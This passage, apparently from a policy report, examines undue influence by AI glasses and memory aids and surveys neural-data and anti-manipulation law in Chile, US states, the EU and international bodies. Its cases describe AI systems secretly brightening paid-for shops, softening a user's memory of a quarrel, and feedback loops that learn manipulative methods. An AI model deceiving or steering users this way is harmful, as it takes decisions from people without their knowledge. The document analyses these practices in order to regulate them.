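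The test leaves out intent, although Susser and colleagues consider it necessary for manipulation. A reviewer who had to prove intent would miss most feedback loops, because nobody at the provider chooses the methods the software develops. The test also leaves out harm, because a secret edit can take a decision away from the user without causing measurable damage. Harm matters more for deciding how urgently to act and how severe a penalty should be.

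### Four cases

| Question | Sponsored shop made brighter | Filter that hides spiders | Memory aid that softens a quarrel | Headphones that mute a beggar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chosen? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Whose goal? | Sponsor's and provider's | User's | Unclear | User's |
| Notice and undo? | No | Can undo, but cannot notice each removal | Only if the original survives | Can undo, but cannot notice each removal |
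| Endorsed once told? | Probably not | Probably | Answer may be unreliable | Probably |
| Result | Undue | Ordinary | Undue | Ordinary for the user |

In the first case, a café pays to have its shopfront look brighter through a pair of glasses, and the provider does not tell the wearer. Everything on the display may be true. The provider could argue that something on a street always stands out, so it does no harm to make it the café. The Stanford Encyclopedia has a counterexample to a similar defence: a passenger on a crowded subway car cannot avoid bumping into people, but he still may not shove a rival for a job out of the door. With a "paid" tag and an off switch, the brightening would count as ordinary advertising by default. Zaire's case suggests that the tag might not reduce the brighter image's influence, so someone would have to measure the effect with the tag in place (see the section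 on auditing).

The spider filter shows why deception alone doesn't make an influence undue. It leaves the user believing that a wall is bare when it is not, but she has a phobia and asked for the filter. Her choice also makes up for her inability to notice each removal. However, avoiding spiders tends to keep a phobia going, so the filter may give her a calm evening while making recovery less likely. In a region with dangerous spiders, it also hides a hazard. A marker over each hidden spider would warn her, but it might frighten her almost as much as the spider. An alert limited to dangerous species would be a reasonable compromise if the software could identify them reliably.

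Suppose a memory aid records an argument in which the user's partner called her selfish and threatened to leave. The next morning's summary says that they "disagreed about money". The provider may want to spare her feelings, or it may have found that people open the app more often after gentle summaries. A kind motive does not excuse the edit, for the same reason it does not excuse the friends who posted the articles about alcohol. Levy's principle also counts against the edit, because the user would object just as much to a similar change in her brain. The summary would be ordinary influence if she had turned on a setting for gentle summaries, knew what it left out, and could open the full transcript.

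The last user sets his headphones to remove the voices of people who ask him for money on his way to work. He chose the effect, knows about it and can switch it off, so it is not undue influence on him. But the man begging outside the station has lost his chance to be heard. The test does not cover this because all five questions concern the user, so bystanders need a separate check (see the section on consent). The result for the user would change if he had only chosen to reduce street noise and the software had classed the man's voice as noise, because he would then be walking past someone without knowing it or having decided to.

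### When the influence has changed the person

The test is weakest when the influence has altered the judgement of the person who has to endorse it. A month after the quarrel, the user may remember only a disagreement about money. If the provider then tells her that it softened the summary, she may reply that the summary seems fair, partly because the edit changed what she remembers. O'Callaghan and colleagues raise this problem in mental health treatment, where asking patients is one way to detect a violation of freedom of thought, but the violation may impair their ability to report it.

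Relying only on her earlier views would not solve the problem, because a reviewer would then have to reject many changes that people come to value. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that later opens up careers and makes her better at examining her own choices. The student might well be grateful. But if a reviewer counted only the person's later views, an influence could pass by changing her thoroughly enough that she approved of it.

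A reviewer can instead compare answers from three sources. The first is users who have not yet tried the feature, although they may not be able to imagine its effects. The second is users who have gone without it for a period and seen the unedited record. In *Allcard v Skinner*, the court held the claimant's delay against her because she had left the sisterhood and had access to independent advice. But someone who takes off a memory aid keeps the memories it helped to form. The third is comparable people who never used the feature, though their answers only show what others would accept. If the answers conflict, the reviewer cannot rely on endorsement and has to return to the default.

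The wording of the question can also sway the answer. There is some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if told that 90% survive than if told that 10% die. A provider that asks users whether they like summaries that "focus on what matters" will probably hear that they do, so someone independent should write the question.

Gradual change is harder still to judge. If a feedback loop adjusts a wearer's labels for a year and her taste in cafés shifts, there is no unedited version of her taste to show her. A comparison with other people could show that the labels changed tastes on average, but not which cafés she would have liked without them.

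## Chile's amendment, the Emotiv ruling and the pending bill

Chile was the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution, and its Supreme Court was the first to rule against a company over a user's brain data. The amendment and the ruling both grew out of Rafael Yuste's campaign. In January 2019, Yuste had his first meeting with Senator Guido Girardi about a pilot amendment, according to the Neurorights Foundation's *Neurorights in Chile*.

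### From five rights to one clause

Girardi and four other senators, from parties of both left and right, submitted the amendment on 7 October 2020. In their motion, reproduced in the official legislative record, Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's *Historia de la Ley N° 21.383* (2024), they reasoned that the law can hold people responsible only if they act of their own will, so a device that bypassed the will would remove the basis of legal responsibility. To show that the danger was close, they cited Elon Musk's company Neuralink, which had demonstrated a wireless brain implant in a pig that August. The implant recorded the pig's brain activity but did not control the pig, so it was better evidence of a threat to privacy than to free will.

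The senators also argued that new threats had led to new rights before. The American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis set out the modern right to privacy in 1890, and in 1983 Germany's Constitutional Court recognised a right to control one's own data. The senators therefore proposed Yuste's five rights for Chile.

Law 21.383 adds a paragraph to article 19, number 1, of Chile's constitution, which already guaranteed life and physical and mental integrity. The new paragraph requires scientific and technological development to serve people and respect their life and integrity. Legislation must set the conditions and limits for using technology on people, and must give special protection to "brain activity" and "the information derived from it". The law does not name any of the five neurorights.

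*Neuroderechos en Chile* (Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri, 2026) attributes the change to the difficulty of defining words such as "mind" and "thoughts". The amendment still covers part of mental privacy by protecting information. It covers identity and free will at most indirectly, through mental integrity, and drops fair access to augmentation and protection from algorithmic bias. The Neurorights Foundation's timeline nevertheless lists a Chilean law of September 2021 establishing rights to personal identity, free will and mental privacy. The amendment contains no such rights, and the bill that would fill in the details is still pending.

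The clause's wording also limits its effect. Anyone in Chile can go to court over a threat to their mental integrity, as they could before 2021. But the clause provides special protection for brain activity only by requiring Congress to legislate, and Congress has not yet passed the law.

The Senate approved the amendment by 37 votes to 0 in principle and 39 to 0 in detail, the Chamber of Deputies approved it by 143 to 0 with one abstention, and it became law on 25 October 2021. Belisario and colleagues suspect that such agreement hides a lack of real debate. They also consider the clause redundant, because Chile already had laws on biomedical research, informed consent in health care and personal data, as well as a constitutional right to privacy. The clause was easy to vote for because it gives no company a specific duty. Whether it was redundant depends on what a court could do with it,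 and Girardi soon brought a case that tested this.

### Girardi against Emotiv

After leaving the Senate, Girardi bought Emotiv's Insight headset from the American company's website. He accepted the terms, created an account and installed the software. Because he chose the free licence over the paid one, he could not export his brain recordings, which stayed on Emotiv's servers. He then filed a *recurso de protección*, a fast court action for people whose constitutional rights are under threat.

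In *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*, Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino report that his complaint cited the risks of hacking, surveillance and re-identification, and of his recordings being reused or sold for purposes he had not agreed to. He also objected that Emotiv kept brain data for scientific and historical research even after a user closed their account. He asked the courts to make Emotiv delete the data immediately and change its privacy policy, and to stop sales of the Insight in Chile until it did.

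Emotiv replied that Girardi had given express consent and could withdraw it, that he had proved no actual harm, and that the headset was not a medical product. It also said that it anonymised and encrypted its research data and stored them apart from users' personal details. This mattered because Chile's 1999 data protection law, Law 19.628, does not protect data that nobody can link to a person.

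The Santiago Court of Appeals rejected the complaint, but the Supreme Court reversed it on 9 August 2023, in case 105.065-2023. It held that Emotiv had violated Girardi's physical and mental integrity and his privacy. Much of its reasoning concerned scientific research on human beings, for which Law 20.120 requires specific informed consent. The court held that what Girardi had agreed to as a consumer could not replace that consent. The judges also had reports from the health authority, which had never evaluated the Insight, and from the customs service, which had found no record of a certificate that the headset needed.

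The court ordered Emotiv to delete everything it had stored from Girardi's use of the headset, without further procedure. It also told the health and customs authorities to make sure that the sale and use of the headset, and the handling of its data, complied with Chilean law, but it did not ban sales itself. Court rulings in Chile bind only in the case they decide, so Emotiv did not have to delete anyone else's recordings.

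Belisario and colleagues describe the lawsuit as staged to lend legitimacy to the pending bill. In their view, Girardi was not a vulnerable consumer and knowingly accepted the contract's risks, because he was a doctor and had sponsored the amendment. He probably bought the headset to sue. But a right to have one's data deleted would be worth little if only the naive could use it, and even Girardi, well informed as he was, could not get his own recordings without paying.

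### No regulator for scores and inferences

In 2024 the health authority, the Instituto de Salud Pública, followed the court's instruction and concluded that the headset was not a medical device and fell outside its ordinary jurisdiction. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* explains that Chilean rules classify medical devices by their intended purpose. Emotiv marketed the Insight for research and personal use, and did not claim that it could diagnose or treat anything.

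The Supreme Court had faulted Emotiv for lacking a health evaluation, but the health authority then found that it had no power to require one, which left part of the ruling without effect. Belisario and colleagues criticise the court for never identifying a legal basis for such a power. A company can apparently sell a brain-sensing headset in Chile without a health review, as long as it makes no medical claims.

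The ruling is also least clear about the information buyers are likely to care about most. Amunátegui Perelló (2025), in *Neurotecnologías y neuroderechos*, notes that scalp sensors give only a poor picture of the brain because the skull is in the way. Software can still use that picture to estimate how alert someone is, or whether something in front of them has caught their interest. Any employer could understand an attention score without the training most would need to interpret a raw recording.

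Suppose a company gives its drivers headsets and keeps only a daily score for each driver. The broad phrase "information derived from" brain activity plausibly covers the score. A manager then writes "poor concentration" in a driver's file, and a program combines that note with delivery times to suggest whom to dismiss. The suggestion depends partly on brain activity, as do many other things in the file by then. The Supreme Court dealt with the data stored on Emotiv's servers and did not decide how far protection extends to information later derived from them.

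The driver could sue, as Girardi did, but a driver who doesn't know about the score has no reason to. Stanford Law School also points out that courts can only provide a remedy after a dispute has begun, and that Chile has no clear regulator for non-medical scores and inferences.

### Would ordinary privacy law have been enough?

Belisario and colleagues argue that the court should have decided the whole case under data protection law. Their best evidence is that Girardi had invoked the existing right under Law 19.628 to have his data deleted, and the court ordered the deletion. They also complain that the court never settled whether brain recordings are personal data, or whether they are sensitive data, which is more strictly protected. Deciding those questions would have helped other users of such headsets more than one deletion did.

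The main difficulty for this argument is Emotiv's claim that its research data were anonymous, because the 1999 law does not cover anonymous data. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues believe the company had only pseudonymised the recordings, replacing names with codes that someone could later trace back, and note that Emotiv never explained how it prevented such tracing. The deletion order supports their view. Emotiv could obey it in full only if it could still identify Girardi's recordings, in which case they were personal data. If it could not identify them, no court could have had them deleted under any law.

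Ordinary privacy law would probably have led to the same deletion. The requirement of separate consent for research came from Law 20.120 of 2006, and the instructions to the two authorities concerned existing health and customs rules. The new clause may have made the judges take the complaint more seriously, but even that is uncertain, since the Court of Appeals also ruled after the amendment and rejected the complaint.

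A better argument for special protection concerns the future more than this case. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues compare brain recordings with tissue samples that hospitals collected before anyone could identify a person from them. Later techniques made those samples personal data, although the donors had never consented to such use. A brain recording that looks anonymous or uninformative today could become personal data in the same way. They also argue that data protection law deals with isolated items of data and takes too little account of what someone can infer from them. Both arguments support stricter rules on storage and inference. A legislature could put such rules in a neurorights law, but it could just as easily put them in a data protection law, as Belisario and colleagues would prefer.

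### The new data protection law

Chile has since rewritten its data protection law. Belisario and colleagues still describe the reform as a bill, but Congress passed it in 2024 as Law 21.719. It creates a data protection agency that can impose fines, which the 1999 law lacked, and it applies to foreign companies that offer products to people in Chile. Several of its rules bear directly on Girardi's complaint and on the drivers' scores:

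- People can obtain a portable copy of their data, so a company would find it harder to reserve exports for paying customers.
- They can object to significant decisions that software makes about them, including decisions based on profiling.
- Companies must assess the impact of high-risk processing before they begin.

The law also gives extra protection to health data, biometric data and data about a person's biological profile. A brain recording might fit any of these categories, depending on how a company collects and uses it, but the agency or a court will have to decide.

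The data protection law is not yet in force. According to Marusic's *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales* (2026), it was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, but the agency was not working by 1 June as planned. Associations of large companies asked for a delay, saying they could not know how the agency would apply the rules. In November Congress agreed to move the start to 15 October 2027 (24 Horas, *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen*, 2026). The delay takes effect only once it is published in the official gazette, so a company that relies on it should check that this happened before 1 December.

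The delay may do little harm if the government uses the time well. According to Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026), an earlier version of the proposal, with a start in December 2027, left the law's substantive duties unchanged. El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) reports that the final version provides for appointing the agency's council early, and that the government expects the agency to set its criteria before October 2027. A column in the same newspaper, *Ley de Datos Personales* (2026), argues that companies should assess the impact of their products without waiting for the agency. This is sensible advice for a maker of headsets or AI glasses, because changing what a device records is much easier before it goes on sale.

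### Bill 13.828-19 and patients who cannot consent

Girardi and his colleagues submitted a second bill, 13.828-19, on the same day as the amendment. It would supply the detailed rules that the constitution now calls for. It would extend the law on biomedical research to neurotechnology and require strict, specific consent for its use. La Tercera's *Neurodatos* reports that the version a Senate committee approved would ban trade in neural data by giving it the same status as organs.

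Doctors and lawyers have mainly criticised the consent rule. In 2021 Ruiz and colleagues warned that it would prohibit brain-computer interfaces for patients who cannot consent. Some of these patients are paralysed and cannot speak, and an interface that turns brain signals into words or choices may be their only way to communicate. They might need the device to give the consent that the law requires before anyone may use it.

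Belisario and colleagues add that the bill's broad definition of neurotechnology would also cover established treatments. Electroconvulsive therapy and deep brain stimulation are sometimes the last option for people with severe psychiatric or neurological illness. Surgeons and anaesthetists monitor the brains of unconscious patients, and doctors treating a stroke or a serious head injury often cannot ask the patient for consent. Their example of spinal stimulation for chronic pain is weaker, since most people with chronic pain can consent.

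The objection is strong, but legislators could correct the fault without abandoning the bill. They could allow a representative to consent on the patient's behalf, with an exception for emergencies, as Chile's law on patients' rights already does for other treatment. They could also exempt devices that only help a patient communicate, subject to review once the patient can express a view. A narrower definition of neurotechnology would protect routine monitoring during surgery. Without these changes, the bill could harm the people who have most to gain from neurotechnology.

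The Chilean philosopher Pablo López Silva asks what the law should do if someone agrees to a precise change in their brain and then suffers severe psychological damage. A rule against unconsented interference would not apply, because the person agreed to the change. The bill's drafters would need to separate the offence of unconsented interference from the ordinary question of who pays when a lawful treatment goes wrong.

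Stanford Law School reports that the bill has passed the Senate and that a committee of the Chamber of Deputies heard presentations on it in the week of 6 April 2026. The committee scheduled a further session with experts, including Yuste, for the following week. Those hearings are the latest reported step, so the bill is still pending in the Chamber. If the deputies amend it, as the medical objections suggest they should, it will have to go back to the Senate. Belisario and colleagues thought the bill unlikely to revive because the president had not renewed the request for urgency that speeds a bill through Congress, but their prediction now looks too pessimistic.

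### What Chile's text means for AI glasses

Most AI glasses record sound and images and have no contact with the brain, so the special protection in Chile's constitution would not apply to their footage, answers or display labels. It would not apply to a gaze tracker either, even one that infers the wearer's interests.

A wearer could still rely on the clause's general requirement that technology respect mental integrity. The Emotiv ruling would help a little, because the Supreme Court found a violation even though the company argued that Girardi had proved no harm. But that case was about storing data without proper consent. A wearer who walked into the wrong café because a sponsor had paid to brighten its shopfront would have to persuade a court that this threatened their mental integrity. The clause doesn't address hidden sponsorship or give users a right to switch an effect off. A complaint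 about misleading advertising would be a more natural route.

Stored recordings are easier to deal with, because a wearer, or a bystander who appears in the footage, can invoke the constitutional right to privacy and ask for deletion under data protection law. Deletion would remove the record but would not correct a false summary the wearer had already read and believed.

Another bill may also protect bystanders. Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026) reports that in July the Chamber approved a bill against deepfakes in principle, with 128 votes in favour. The bill recognises a "right to digital integrity" and places duties on platforms and content creators. Depending on its final wording, it could cover a filter that alters a stranger's face in a video the user then posts, but it would be less likely to cover an alteration that only the wearer sees.

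The position would change if glasses or earphones gained brain sensors. Amunátegui Perelló notes that Apple has patented a way to build them into its AirPods, and recordings from such a product would clearly be information derived from brain activity. The wristband that comes with Meta's Ray-Ban Display is a harder case. It detects electrical signals from the forearm muscles so that small finger movements can control the glasses. A court could treat these signals as derived from brain activity because every such movement starts with a command from the brain, but the same reasoning would cover anything a person types on a keyboard.

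## Laws on neural data and manipulation outside Chile

Outside Chile, rules on neural data and manipulation differ mainly in what triggers them. A source-based rule applies to information from a particular source, such as a sensor on the scalp. A use-based rule applies to what someone does with information, such as estimating a worker's mood. An effect-based rule applies to what a system does to a person, such as leading them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. The difference matters for AI glasses because a provider can steer a wearer with an undisclosed sponsored label without collecting any neural data.

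### Six US states

Colorado passed the first US law on neural data in 2024, and California followed within months. Montana, Connecticut and Vermont had joined them by the summer of 2026, bringing the count to five states (Pluribus News, 2026). Delaware became the sixth in September. These laws have met little opposition. When a constituent suggested a law to the Colorado legislator Cathy Kipp, she asked who could be against people owning their own brain data (The Colorado Sun, 2025). *US State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (Collins, 2026) reports that California's legislature approved its bill 38–0 in one chamber and 76–0 in the other.

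The states agree much less on how to define neural data. *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) compares the four earliest laws. They differ on whether they cover both the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord) and the peripheral nervous system (the nerves that connect these to the rest of the body), and on how they treat conclusions drawn from other bodily signals.

| State | In force | Nerves covered | Inferences from non-neural signals | Main limit |
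|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Central and peripheral | Not expressly excluded | Covers only data used, or meant for use, to identify someone |
| California | January 2025 | Central and peripheral | Excluded | Stricter rules apply only when a company uses the data to infer something about a person |
| Montana | October 2025 | Central and peripheral | Excluded, along with pupil dilation, movement and breathing rate | May bind only companies that handle genetic data |
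| Connecticut | July 2026 | Central only | Not expressly excluded | Leaves out signals from peripheral nerves |

Almost every one of these states would treat Meta's wristband differently. California's definition could plausibly include the muscle signals it detects, because peripheral nerves trigger them, but Connecticut's could not. Montana's law covers peripheral nerves but excludes "motor activity", and a company could argue that finger movements fall under that exclusion. Colorado's law would cover the signals only if someone used them to identify the wearer.

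Colorado's law also excludes the most likely consumer uses, because it is limited to data used for identification. The law firm Alston & Bird (2024) pointed out soon after the law passed that companies do not track attention in order to identify people. Another firm, Cooley, calls the wording ambiguous but says most commentators also read it as limited to identification. The law would cover brain signals used in place of a password, which researchers are developing. It would not protect a driver whose employer scores his concentration, both because the scoring is not meant to identify him and because the law exempts employee data. California's privacy act has covered employees since 2023, so the same driver would have some protection there.

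Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) describes Montana's law as the most extensive of the four, with detailed consent requirements for collection, marketing, research and disclosure. But the legislature put these duties into a genetic privacy law and kept its definition of the companies covered, which must sell genetic tests or collect, use or analyse genetic data. Victory suspects that lawmakers carried the definition over by accident. A company that makes only headsets could argue that the law does not apply to it.

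Connecticut's definition is the simplest. It covers "any information" generated by measuring the central nervous system, which probably includes an attention score calculated from a scalp recording. *Neural Data State Tracker Chart* (Spivack and Victory, 2025) lists a threshold of 35,000 consumers, but the law also applies to companies below that threshold if they control sensitive data.

### Delaware, Vermont and the step towards inferences

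Delaware's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and goes further than the older ones. Companies will need opt-in consent to process neural data and will have to treat inferences as sensitive when they are "used to reveal or identify" a sensitive category, according to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026). If software in a pair of glasses used eye movements to infer that the wearer had a neurological disease, that inference would be sensitive even though the glasses had not measured nerve activity. An inference that the wearer liked a particular café would probably not be sensitive, because taste in cafés is not a sensitive category.

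The same law gives workers protections they lack in most states when an outside company reports on them to their employer. Suppose the maker of a headset sends a driver's attention score to his employer, which then dismisses him. As the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*, before sending the score, the maker must have a contract that requires the employer to tell the driver about the decision, describe the data behind it, and let him ask for a human review. The driver can also find out who has received reports about him in the past two years. These duties would probably not arise if the employer calculated the score itself, because no outside company would be passing on a report.

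Vermont passed two laws in 2026. One is a general privacy act that classifies neural data as sensitive and is due to take effect in January 2028. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* (2026) reports that a company will need consent to process such data, and that the processing must also be reasonably necessary for the purpose for which the data were collected. People will be able to see inferences a company has drawn about them. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act.

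The other law, Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights* (2026), looks more like the Neurorights Foundation's campaign. It recognises six rights, including mental and neural data privacy, freedom of thought, and protection from unauthorised changes to "mental functions critical to personality". But it doesn't define neurotechnology or impose duties on companies. It leaves definitions to an advisory council, which must report by 15 January 2027. The original bill would have prohibited electronic devices from bypassing people's conscious decision-making without their consent, but the legislature left this out of the final act. Because the prohibition was based on a device's effect, it could have applied to more than brain sensors.

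### The MIND Act

The US Congress has not passed a law on neural data. Federal health privacy rules cover brain recordings in hospitals and clinics, but most consumer recordings are made elsewhere, as Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) notes.

Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey introduced the Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act, or MIND Act, in September 2025. It would instruct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, to study neural data and recommend rules within a year, but it would not regulate companies directly. The study would also cover signals such as eye movements, heart rate and tone of voice when companies can use them to infer mental states, so its scope would be wider than that of most state laws.

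The Machine Herald's *Neural Data Privacy Bills Sweep Across US States* (2026), an AI-written news report, listed the bill as still awaiting action in April 2026, and there is no sign that Congress has passed it since. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Reading emotions at work in the EU

The EU's AI Act has a use-based rule that is directly relevant to the driver's score. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Biometric data include physiological characteristics, so the ban can cover brain recordings as well as camera images, and an employer could not avoid it by replacing a headset with a webcam.

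Deciding what counts as an emotion is difficult. The act's preamble excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and lists detecting tired drivers as an example of a lawful use. But the European Commission's guidelines treat a school's use of emotion recognition to infer pupils' interest and attention as prohibited. A haulage company could therefore warn a driver who was falling asleep, but would run a serious risk of breaking the law if it ranked drivers by how interested they seemed.

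### The EU ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act is the most important effect-based rule for mediating systems. It applies whether or not a system uses neural data, and it binds companies that supply or use AI systems in the EU. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines explain how it interprets the ban, but they do not bind the courts.

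A regulator has to establish four elements, illustrated here by the café that secretly pays to look brighter through AI glasses.

**Technique.** The ban applies only if the system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The highlight is probably not subliminal, because the wearer can see the bright shopfront. It would be if the glasses flashed the café's logo too briefly for her to notice. A regulator would have a stronger case that the highlight is deceptive, because it looks like a neutral navigation aid but is an advertisement. The provider would reply that the café exists, the label is accurate, and the act doesn't require maps to give every building equal weight. That reply is weak if the provider told customers that its labels show what is most relevant to them.

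A feedback loop can also meet this element. Under the guidelines, a system may be manipulative even if nobody designed it to be, for instance because it learned manipulative methods from its training data. The guidelines also discuss a game, controlled by a brain-sensing headset, that could secretly train players to reveal private information such as bank details.

**Distorted behaviour.** The technique must have the aim or the effect of materially changing what people do. Either is enough, so a regulator need not prove that the provider intended the change. If 30 out of 100 wearers enter the café when all the shopfronts look equally bright, and 60 do when the café is highlighted, that would be good evidence of a material effect. A rise from 30 to 32 would not be, since chance could easily explain it.

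**Impaired decision.** The change in behaviour must come from appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, and they must choose something they would not otherwise have chosen. A wearer who doesn't know the highlight was paid for lacks a fact that might have led her to look further down the street. But that may not be enough if she would have chosen the café anyway. The provider could test this by showing another group the same highlight with a "paid" tag. If just as many people went in, hiding the payment would have made little difference.

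The decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The guidelines include physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. Under them, regulators should consider how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, whether it builds up over time, and whether it is reversible.

The café case will usually not involve significant harm. If the wearer pays €1 more for coffee on each of 220 working days, she loses €220 in a year, which few people would call significant. The result could be different if the highlighted shop were a bookmaker and the wearer had a gambling problem. The act also separately bans exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. This ban also requires significant harm, but it might apply to glasses that highlight an expensive lender for people in debt.

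The harm requirement leaves much undue influence lawful under the AI Act. A threshold is reasonable because fines this large would be out of proportion to a loss as small as an overpriced coffee, and almost any effective advertisement might otherwise invite an investigation. But a provider can steer millions of people slightly without causing any one of them a loss worth investigating. Counting cumulative harm helps only if somebody keeps records long enough to add it up.

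The Commission's guidelines do not treat personalised advertising as manipulative in itself, and the act's preamble protects common commercial practices that comply with the law. Hidden sponsorship gains little from that protection because it is likely to break consumer law.

### What consumer law already covers

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, fits the café case much better than the AI Act does. Under the directive, a business misleads consumers if it hides the commercial purpose of a practice and this is likely to make an average consumer take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise take. The directive does not require proof of significant harm. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Trento Sviluppo* (2013) that entering a shop counts as such a decision, and this is what the highlight is meant to get people to do.

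A spoken recommendation may be easier still to challenge. A wearer might ask for nearby cafés when the provider has sold the top position. An amendment to the directive bans paid ranking in search results unless the provider clearly discloses it, and the ban applies without proof that the payment changed anyone's decision. Lawyers could dispute whether a label that appears without a request counts as a search result, but the general rule on hidden commercial purpose would still apply.

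In the United States, the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices under a law that predates neurotechnology by decades. It has long held that an advertisement can be deceptive if it hides that it is an advertisement, even when every claim about the product is true. Antonopoulos, in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, writes that the FTC's authority covers the collection and sharing of neural data, and that its rule requiring companies to report health data breaches probably applies too. He considers it a weakness that the FTC has to apply its tests case by case. The agency also has no direct power over medical devices, which the Food and Drug Administration regulates.

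Consumer law works less well when manipulation does not affect a purchase. For example, a memory aid that describes a quarrel as a disagreement may change what its user believes about her marriage. In the EU, a regulator might still have a case if the provider softened the summary to keep her using a paid service, because the Commission interprets "transactional decision" broadly enough to include continuing to scroll through a feed. That argument would not work against an employer who edited a worker's record of a meeting, or a government that altered what people saw at a protest, because neither is selling anything to a consumer.

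### UNESCO, the UN, the OECD and the European Group on Ethics

Four international bodies published texts on neurotechnology between November 2025 and October 2026. None can by itself force a company to change a product.

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology has the broadest support, since the organisation's 194 member states adopted it. It also covers the widest range of data. According to a guide by UNESCO's Canadian, German and British commissions, it includes eye tracking, heart rate variability and skin conductance when they can be used to infer mental states. It would therefore cover gaze data from AI glasses, which Montana's law would not.

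The Recommendation covers influence as well as privacy. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, the Recommendation urges governments to ban manipulative uses of neural data in recommender systems and the use of neurotechnology for marketing during sleep. It also calls for limits on using neural data for nudging, or steering choices by how they are presented, and for a simple way to opt out on glasses and earbuds with neural sensors. It says employers should use neurotechnology only with each worker's consent and after consulting workers collectively.

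The marketing provisions may cover less than they seem to. In 2021 the brewer Molson Coors invited people to watch a video before bed and play a soundtrack overnight so that they would dream about its beer. A ban on using neurotechnology to market to people while they sleep might not stop this, because a video and a loudspeaker are not neurotechnology. For the same reason, it would not cover a café label that a provider ranked by payment alone.

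UNESCO's constitution requires members to submit a recommendation to their national authorities within a year, but doesn't require them to turn it into law. The United States, where Meta and Emotiv are based, announced in 2025 that it would leave the organisation at the end of 2026. The text could still influence legislation elsewhere. Inside Privacy notes that the EU AI Act drew partly on UNESCO's earlier recommendation on AI.

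The UN Secretary-General's report, A/81/351, concentrates on police, courts and prisons. According to Global Issues, it defines neural data by source, as information about the structure, activity and function of the nervous system. Besides the bans on compulsory lie detection and memory decoding, the report recommends independent scientific validation before a court admits evidence from neurotechnology. It also recommends legal limits on the sale and reuse of neural data, which would affect consumer companies.

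Inside BCI describes a test that Indian police have used since the 2000s, in which a suspect wears a headset and listens to statements about a crime while software looks for signs that they experienced it. In 2010 India's Supreme Court ruled that forcing a person to take a related brain-wave test breached the protection against self-incrimination, but it still allowed tests with consent. The Secretary-General wants judges to examine such consent very strictly, because a suspect in custody may feel unable to refuse.

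The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, released a paper on neural data in October 2026. LaCasse reports in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues* that the study involved 16 neurotechnology companies in six countries. The companies generally separated physiological data from "inferred data", such as conclusions about emotions, and from two other classes less related to the body. The OECD's analysts concluded that rules should depend on context, purpose and risk, because companies collect and use the data in such different ways.

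The study also found that the companies dealt with medical device regulators, but almost none reported contact with data protection authorities. Sixteen companies are too few to represent the industry, but if the pattern is common, the officials who regulate attention scores and other inferences may know little about the products that generate them. Britain's privacy regulator plans to consult the public in early 2027 on guidance about neural data.

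The European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, thinks data rules are too narrow a starting point. In its September 2026 statement, published by the Ethics Advice Mechanism, it asks policymakers to look at whole "neuro-AI infrastructures", meaning the devices, data pipelines, models, cloud services and business practices used to collect brain signals and respond to them. This approach suits mediating systems because an inspector who looked only at the data from a wristband would miss the advertising contract that decided which café its wearer saw first. But "infrastructure" covers so much that a legislator would still have to decide which company owes which duty, and to whom.

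### Should the law regulate by source or by use?

José M. Muñoz, a Harvard-affiliated researcher who contributed to a legal brief supporting Girardi in the Emotiv case, wants lawmakers to regulate neural data by its use rather than its origin in the nervous system. In The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026), he argues that this would protect people without halting basic research. Differing state definitions make it harder for laboratories to collect and share recordings. A rule based only on source would treat a brain scan the same way whether a scientist reused it to study vision or an insurer used it to set a premium, although the risks are very different.

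This argument is weaker where legislators have already exempted research. Vermont's privacy act, for example, exempts scientific research in the public interest that has the required safeguards. Even with an exemption, though, a university that shares recordings across state lines may still have to check several conflicting definitions.

Victory objects more broadly that source-based laws cover both too much and too little. Some definitions, read literally, could make ordinary keystrokes sensitive data. If lawmakers exclude the physical effects of nerve activity to avoid this, they also exclude heart rate, breathing and speech, which together may reveal more about someone's emotions than a cheap scalp sensor does. Stanford Law School's *What Are Neural Data?* (2024) cites Patrick Magee, Ienca and Farahany for the similar view that neural data are too narrow a target.

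*Beyond neural data* (Pintarelli and Oxley, 2025) also calls for protection against inferences about people's mental and health states, whatever technology is used. Thomas Oxley runs Synchron, which makes brain implants, and his company would benefit if legislators spread the regulatory burden to makers of smartwatches and phones. He may still be right, since far more people wear a smartwatch than have an implant.

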